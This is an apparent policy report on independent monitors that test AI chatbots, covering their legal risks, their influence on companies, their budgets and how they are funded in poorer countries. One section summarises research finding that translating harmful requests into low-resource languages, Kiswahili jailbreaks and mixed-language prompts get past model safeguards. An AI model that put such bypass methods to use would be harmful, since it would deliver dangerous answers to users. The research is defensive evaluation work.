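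Rubio said they had "led organized efforts to coerce American platforms to censor" views they opposed. This description is partly accurate, since Breton had threatened a platform with legal penalties and CCDH had urged advertisers to put pressure on platforms. But only Breton had held government power. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research (2026) argued in its lawsuit against the policy that the First Amendment forbids censorship only by governments, so accusing private people of "censoring Americans" makes little sense.

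Ahmed had the most to lose because he lives in the United States as a permanent resident, and Rubio had also declared him deportable. Shortly after midnight on Christmas Day, a judge in New York temporarily barred officials from detaining him, according to JURIST's *US federal judge blocks deportation bid against online disinformation researcher Imran Ahmed* (2025).

The policy affected many people whom Rubio never named. The coalition has about 500 members in 47 countries. Some members who are not US citizens narrowed their research, stopped speaking in public or avoided conferences, and a few planned to leave the country. The coalition suspended its in-person events in the United States and planned an extra summit in 2026, at considerable cost, to protect its international members. Some members also withheld their contributions from its reports. These accounts come from the coalition's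 side of the lawsuit. The government argued that the coalition had suffered no injury, according to Law360's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio et al* (2026).

On July 14, 2026, Chief Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy while the case continues. He concluded that the court could review it and that it probably burdened protected speech because of the speaker's viewpoint. The coalition has since asked him to clarify the order, and the Knight Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* lists that request as undecided.

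The five people worked mainly on social media, but the cable's list of suspect jobs could easily include people who test chatbots. A German researcher who checks whether ChatGPT repeats false claims about an election is working on misinformation, and an official might describe publishing the errors as pressing an American company to suppress speech. Until the case ends, a European monitor that wants to work with an American university has to consider this risk. Holding joint meetings in Europe and limiting the American partner to remote work would reduce it.

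### Changes that followed monitors' reports

The case of Kumma, a talking teddy bear that ran on an OpenAI model, shows an unusually clear link between an outside test and a company's response. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, reported that the bear had told its testers where to find knives and had discussed sexual subjects in detail. Within days OpenAI suspended the manufacturer, FoloToy, for breaking its rules, and FoloToy stopped selling the bear. FoloToy resumed sales before the end of the month, after what it described as a safety review, and the group had to test the bear again to find out what had changed.

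Most effects are harder to trace because companies constantly update their products. In 2024, AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit, found a good way around this. It tested Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini and two OpenAI models with 817 prompts about elections in three German states, two of which voted on September 1 and the third on September 22. AlgorithmWatch told the companies what it had found about the first two elections, then used the third to see whether the answers changed. Only Microsoft's answers changed.

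Microsoft may already have been planning the change, but the three weeks between the elections left little time for a coincidence. The other two companies provide a rough comparison, and they apparently did nothing, which also shows the limits of a monitor's influence.

The evidence from the American midterms is weaker. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's answers to election questions, and Anthropic said it had recently changed Claude's default instructions to handle requests for voting advice better. In Bot Mutiny's account of these statements, neither company credited IFPG or NPR. Johnson reported in CyberScoop that Google's AI had changed its election answers between two rounds of another study. The change could be a response to the first round or an ordinary pre-election update. States United's *AI and Elections* describes a test in which accuracy had improved but the answers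 often did not mention official websites.

The BBC's figures raise the same question. BBC journalists found significant problems in 51% of 362 answers in their first study, published in February 2025. In the BBC's part of the later international test, the figure was 37%. The EBU report describes this as an improvement but warns against comparing the first study with the combined results of all 22 broadcasters. The assistants might have improved even without the BBC's criticism.

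Regulators sometimes act on monitors' complaints. In January 2025 Euroconsumers, a group of European consumer associations, complained to Italy's data protection authority about the privacy practices of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. The authority demanded information from the company and, within days, ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. Euroconsumers' lawyers could assess those practices largely from published documents, so the complaint cost far less than testing thousands of the chatbot's answers would have.

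A year later, in early January 2026, journalists, victims, several governments and AI Forensics all raised the alarm about Grok's sexualised images. X restricted the feature in the middle of the month, and the European Commission opened its investigation on January 26. CCDH estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, but it published the figure after X had begun to restrict the feature, so the estimate can't have prompted the restriction. It may still have helped regulators understand the scale of the problem.

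Monitors could measure their influence better by reporting only some of their findings at first. Suppose a monitor finds 100 wrong answers about consumer rights, sends a random 50 to the company and tests all 100 again a month later. If the company has corrected 40 of the reported answers and 10 of the others, the monitor can take credit for about 30 corrections. The corrections to unreported answers would suggest that the model had improved generally, or that the company had fixed the underlying cause of some errors. A month's delay would do little harm for an error about toaster refunds, but it would be wrong to hold back errors about voting deadlines or suicide.

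## What monitors in countries with less money and weaker protection would need

Nearly all the monitors described so far, and most other outside testers, work in Europe or North America. All eight founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the network behind the AEF-1 standard, are in the United States or the United Kingdom. Parents in Nairobi can use the same chatbots as parents in London, but far fewer people check the answers that parents in Nairobi get.

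### Where the testing happens

Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, counted fewer than 20 published outside audits and assessments of deployed AI systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia over the past decade. They found no fully published audit in Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. They contrast this with a British government study that identified 524 firms selling AI assurance in the United Kingdom. The comparison is uneven, since many of those firms may never have published an audit, but different definitions can't explain a gap this large. Their organisation, Eticas, carries out audits and would benefit if funders paid for more of them.

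Galdon Clavell and Magaard blame a lack of money more than a lack of skill. Every evaluation they describe from their own work happened because a development bank, an aid agency or a UN programme chose to pay for it. Whoever commissioned the work could also withhold the results, and two audits of government systems in Latin America that Eticas finished were never released by the institutions concerned. In one, Eticas found that a model that scored 3.9 million children for risk had missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities separated from their families.

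### What studies have found in other languages

AI companies do most of their safety training in English, and the protection is often weaker in languages with little training data. In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into such languages and got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time. In English the rate was under 1%, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026).

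GPT-4 is an old model now, but later research still finds a gap. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and concluded that safety remains much weaker in these languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measured the signal inside models that normally precedes a refusal, and found that it was usually less than a tenth as strong for harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic or Swahili as for those in English. This helps explain the failures, though it doesn't measure how often users get a harmful answer.

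*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gap in a February 2025 test by government AI institutes. Two open models gave acceptable answers in nine other languages at rates within about 10 to 15% of the English rate, and on privacy they did worse in English than in the other languages. But when testers tried jailbreaks in Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably only about half the time. Both models were fairly small, so the results are weak evidence about today's most popular chatbots.

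*IndicSafe* (2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages and reports that safety verdicts on the same prompt agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. This is less alarming than it sounds if all 12 verdicts had to match, because a model that independently gave its usual verdict 84% of the time in each language would match in all 12 about 12% of the time.

Tests translated from English would miss some of the worst failures. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which an OpenAI open model, answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. A tester in California would be unlikely to know to ask about those products. People in many African cities also mix languages within a sentence, and several studies have found that mixing languages weakens safeguards.

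AI judges (models that grade other models' answers) could make this testing cheaper, but they are often unreliable in the same languages. In a later exercise by the institutes, in July 2025, AI judges disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of answers, depending on the judge. Adan and colleagues report that disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kiswahili had not been among the worst languages in the February exercise. A judge that works on one kind of test may therefore fail on the next, so a monitor needs people to read the answers.

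### A small monitor's yearly budget

Suppose one monitor in the United States and another in Kenya each test four chatbots in three local languages. They ask 150 questions per language, repeat each question once, and do the whole test four times a year. That produces 14,400 answers:

4 chatbots × 3 languages × 150 questions × 2 runs × 4 rounds = 14,400

Reading the answers takes 1,500 hours if a rater needs five minutes for each and a second rater checks a quarter of them. Assuming, as before, 2,000 tokens per conversation and $10 per million tokens, running the models costs $288, or $480 if two of the languages need twice as many tokens as English. That is plausible because models tend to split text in less common languages into more tokens. The table rounds up and adds 12 subscriptions at $20 a month so monitors can also check what ordinary users see. All the prices and wages are assumptions.

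| Yearly cost | United States | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 full-time staff, at $90,000 or $30,000 each | $225,000 | $75,000 |
| 1,500 hours of rating, at $30 or $6 an hour | $45,000 | $9,000 |
| Adapting 300 questions to two more languages, at $10 or $4 each | $3,000 | $1,200 |
| Use of the chatbots | $3,400 | $3,400 |
| 40 hours of local legal advice, at $400 or $100 an hour | $16,000 | $4,000 |
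| 15 hours of advice from a US lawyer, at $400 an hour | – | $6,000 |
| Office, accounts and insurance | $30,000 | $12,000 |
| **Total** | **$322,400** | **$110,600** |

The Kenyan monitor costs about a third as much, almost entirely because of lower pay. Even if it had to double salaries to keep staff from leaving for technology companies, it would cost only $185,600. It shouldn't save money on raters, who may spend days reading about violence and suicide. In 2023 *Time* magazine reported that a contractor had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label violent and sexual text for OpenAI.

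If a chatbot got 20% of answers wrong in English and 34% wrong in Kiswahili, a monitor asking 150 questions per language would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference in one round. This modest test would often miss a smaller difference. Testing difficult subjects would cost more. If each answer took 20 minutes to judge, rating would cost the Kenyan monitor another $27,000 and the American monitor another $135,000.

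Bounties couldn't support either monitor. OpenAI's safety programme was recently paying an average of $250 per accepted report, so the Kenyan group would need 442 accepted reports a year. The programme had paid for only six by late spring 2026. Three of OpenAI's $50,000 biology prizes would be enough, but the group couldn't win them by testing consumer advice in Kiswahili.

Grants are a better match. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation committed $73.5 million to 144 organisations working on AI for the public good, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard. That averages about $510,000 each, enough to fund the Kenyan monitor for four and a half years. However, they found that this foundation and two other large new initiatives mostly support work such as policy research, advocacy and journalism, and that none of the three requires independent testing of the AI systems it helps fund.

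Funders could give monitors a steady income by adding such a requirement. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership to support health, education and economic programmes in poorer countries with grants, technical help and free use of Claude. One percent of that sum, held by an organisation independent of both, would pay for about 18 years of the Kenyan monitor's work.

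### Sharing the cost of tests

Consumer groups pool their product tests across borders through International Consumer Research and Testing (ICRT), a nonprofit they own. It has more than 30 members in 34 countries, runs over 60 continuous joint tests, and uses about 50 independent laboratories. A washing machine sold in several countries needs only one laboratory test, and each member can publish the results. ICRT's *Our Work* reports that joint testing saves a member between 30% and 99% of the cost of doing the same test alone. The Hong Kong Consumer Council said in 2004 that it could not have done some of these tests locally because it lacked the equipment, expertise or money.

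The central organisation doesn't have to be large. Endole's *International Consumer Research And Testing Limited* lists fewer than 50 employees for ICRT's British company.

Groups that test chatbots would save less by sharing because they test in different languages. Ten monitors could still share a programmer, the testing software and a US lawyer. If the programmer cost $90,000, the Kenyan group's share would be $9,000 instead of the $30,000 it would pay to hire its own, and its bill for US legal advice would fall from $6,000 to $600. It would save about $26,000 in total, or 24% of its budget, but would still have to pay people to write questions about Kenyan life and read the answers. Sharing would also make results easier to compare, since every group would use the same software and measures.

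The main limit is membership, since ICRT lists members in Asia, Oceania, Europe and the Americas but none in Africa. Suitable groups probably exist, because Consumers International, the wider federation of consumer groups, has claimed more than 200 members in over 100 countries. ICRT could offer a cheaper membership for AI tests alone, with fees based on each group's income. A poor group could cover part of its fee by doing work, such as rating AI answers in Kiswahili for a British member's report.

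### Joint tests by governments

The government institutes have divided such work in their joint tests. In the February 2025 exercise, Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on its own platform, and Kenyan staff rated and analysed the Kiswahili answers. In July Kenya contributed ten new tasks, and the lead institute ran them.

A lack of money doesn't fully explain Kenya's role, because Adan and colleagues found no record of Canada running models either. Both countries may have chosen to specialise. But the budget above suggests there was little financial reason to run everything in one place, because running the models is one of the cheapest parts of a test that uses the companies' programming interfaces. An organiser could give every participant access and let each rerun its own section.

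Monitors can benefit from these exercises without joining them. The institutes published the datasets from the February exercise, so a Kenyan group could reuse the Kiswahili questions to test newer chatbots. The published results are less useful to consumers choosing between the two models tested. The models' scores in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 percentage points, but the results don't identify which model did worse.

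Regional AI funds have supported little of this work. African governments announced a $60 billion continental AI fund in 2025, but it is for infrastructure, talent and companies. The Lacuna Fund pays for datasets, including some in African languages, and requires grantees to make them public. It helped pay for IrokoBench, a set of tests in 17 African languages, but the researchers also needed support from Oracle, OpenAI, Google and Cohere. All five sources were short-term, and three of the companies make AI models that such a test might cover.

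### Sharing the risk of a lawsuit

Neither of the two monitors in the budget could afford to defend itself against a serious lawsuit. A $2 million defence would use up six years of the American group's income and 18 years of the Kenyan group's.

Existing legal defence funds would help only some monitors. The Security Research Legal Defense Fund, an American nonprofit that Google helped to start in 2023, pays for lawyers for people in legal trouble over good-faith security research. A tester who found a way into other families' accounts might qualify, but one who showed that a chatbot gives women worse business advice probably wouldn't. The Digital Freedom Fund supports court cases about digital rights, but only in Europe, and it looks for cases that could affect more than the people involved. A Kenyan monitor may have a better chance with Media Defence, a London charity that helps journalists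 and independent media around the world, if it can present its reports as journalism.

All three choose which cases to support, so a monitor can't be sure of help before it publishes. A mutual fund could promise help in advance. Suppose 40 monitors join, and each has a 2% chance every year of facing a lawsuit that costs $500,000 to defend. The expected cost is $10,000 per member a year. But the members' combined payments of $400,000 wouldn't cover one lawsuit, and there is a 19% chance of two or more in a year. A donor would need to provide perhaps $1 million at the start. The fund would also need to charge according to income, since $10,000 is 9% of the Kenyan group's budget but trivial for a large consumer association.

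Reporters Shield already does something similar for investigative journalism. Its members pay yearly dues and get help defending against lawsuits intended to silence them. The US Agency for International Development helped pay for its launch in 2023, and the US government shut that agency down two years later. A fund for monitors therefore shouldn't rely on one government for its reserve.

### Getting the money to the monitor

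Sanctions can make it difficult for donors to pay monitors in some countries. American sanctions prohibit most payments to people in countries such as Iran and North Korea, and companies often block more payments than the law requires, to be safe. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the bounty platform HackerOne stopped paying researchers in Russia and Belarus. Some Ukrainians also temporarily lost access to their earnings, and the company apologised.

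Laws on foreign funding affect monitors more than bounty hunters, because these laws usually apply to organisations that accept grants. India requires nonprofits to register before they take foreign donations and to receive the money through one branch of the State Bank of India in New Delhi. Since 2020 it has also barred them from passing foreign donations on to other groups, so an Indian organisation couldn't use that money to run a regional fund. In 2025 Georgia began requiring government approval for foreign grants, and El Salvador introduced a 30% tax on many foreign payments to organisations it treats as foreign agents. A monitor that owed this tax would need a $158,000 grant to keep $110,600.

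Kenya is more open. In 2013 its parliament rejected a proposal to limit foreign money to 15% of a nonprofit's income. Under that limit, the monitor in the example could have received at most $16,590 from abroad.

US rules also generally require an American private foundation either to establish that a foreign group is equivalent to a US charity or to supervise how it spends the grant. Many foundations therefore prefer large, familiar organisations, or pay an intermediary to handle the grant. If the intermediary keeps 10%, the Kenyan monitor needs a grant of about $122,900.

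A contract for services can sometimes avoid these problems, because many foreign-funding laws treat fees for work differently from donations. For example, a British consumer group could pay an Indian group to rate 5,000 answers in Hindi. But fees may be taxable, and the customer decides what to test. A monitor that depends on such contracts for its income would have little time for its own questions.

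### Which parts of bounties and audits would transfer

The table shows how five features of bounties and audits would apply to a monitor in a country such as Kenya. A retainer is a fixed, regular payment for an agreed amount of work.

| Arrangement | What it needs in order to work | Does the monitor have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per finding | Rules that accept the monitor's kind of finding, and savings to live on in the meantime | Rarely |
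| Retainer | A payer with money for several years and no stake in the results | Not yet |
| Neutral assignment | Several qualified testers in each language, and access to the system | In part |
| Contractual safe harbour | A company willing to sign, and an affordable way to enforce the promise | Not on its own |
| Publication credit | Freedom to publish, and donors or employers who value the result | Mostly |

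Pay per finding transfers worst to these countries, because the Kenyan monitor needs a steady $6,250 a month for salaries. Bounties also come from AI companies, so a monitor that depended on them would no longer be independent. A foundation could offer its own rewards for well-documented failures in neglected languages. These would suit students and freelance testers, who could pass their best leads to a monitor for a full test.

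A retainer suits the monitor much better. About $9,200 a month would cover the Kenyan group's whole budget, and the group could repeat the same test after every major update. The money would have to come from donors or a pooled fund like those proposed for auditors. The funder should commit for at least three years, so that one unpopular report doesn't put the next year's salaries at risk.

Neutral assignment fails if only one group can do the work. A fund might find just one qualified monitor for Luo, a language spoken mainly in Kenya and Tanzania, so random selection would make no difference. For Kiswahili, the fund could let the Kenyan monitor do the main test and have a university in Tanzania repeat a random fifth of it. Repeating a random sample is the part of the Gujarat experiment that a small field can most easily copy.

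A small monitor will find it hard to negotiate a safe harbour, because an AI company loses little by ignoring it. Thirty consumer groups with millions of subscribers would be harder to ignore, and they could ask for one agreement that authorises testing in every member's country, keeps accounts open during a test, and sends disputes to an arbitrator who works online at the company's expense. The agreement still couldn't stop a local prosecutor from bringing charges, and a monitor whose government dislikes its findings may need protection from that government more than from the company.

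Publication credit is the easiest form of support to extend to these countries, since anyone with an ordinary account can test a chatbot and publish the results. But people can be credited as authors while having little control over the work. Adan and colleagues describe a Spanish-led study of AI for reading pregnancy scans, which listed ten clinicians and researchers from African institutions as authors for collecting images. The Spanish team designed the study and analysed the results. The study needed only one ordinary graphics card, so the cost of equipment didn't keep the African hospitals out of the analysis.

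Of the 12 African projects in the same paper, only two reached high independence. Sunbird AI in Uganda ran one, using a foundation grant to pay for about 20 hours of computing on high-end chips. South African universities ran the other, using their own computers, some paid cloud services and volunteers. Neither had a large computing budget, but both chose their own questions, ran their own tests and published the results.

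### Whether richer countries' monitors could do it instead

Building new monitors may seem wasteful when large ones already exist. Many flaws are in models that people use worldwide, so a repair prompted by a British test also helps users in Kenya. A group in London can hire Kiswahili speakers, reach most models through the same programming interfaces, and publish with less fear of its government. Public broadcasters such as the BBC and Germany's DW already employ journalists who work in Kiswahili and Hausa.

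For some tests, such as checking whether a chatbot gives instructions for self-harm in Hausa, it hardly matters where the tester lives. But a London group might never notice that a company hasn't switched on its parental warnings in Kenya. The group could disguise its location, but that may break the company's terms, and the company may also use phone numbers or payment details to decide which features a user gets.

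Monitors in richer countries also tend to test what their own members use, which leaves out many of the AI systems that Eticas assessed in Africa and Asia. Galdon Clavell and Magaard's examples include a Kenyan chatbot for finding government services and another that gives farmers weather advice. Even to test the large chatbots, someone has to know which questions matter locally, such as which products in a Nigerian market are toxic.

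The most sensible division of work is for the larger organisations to supply software, legal help and long-term money, and for local groups to choose the questions, judge the answers and publish under their own names. The local group should also have its own access to the models and a copy of all the data, so that it could carry on testing if its partner lost interest. This would add little to the cost, since running the models takes a few hundred dollars a year.
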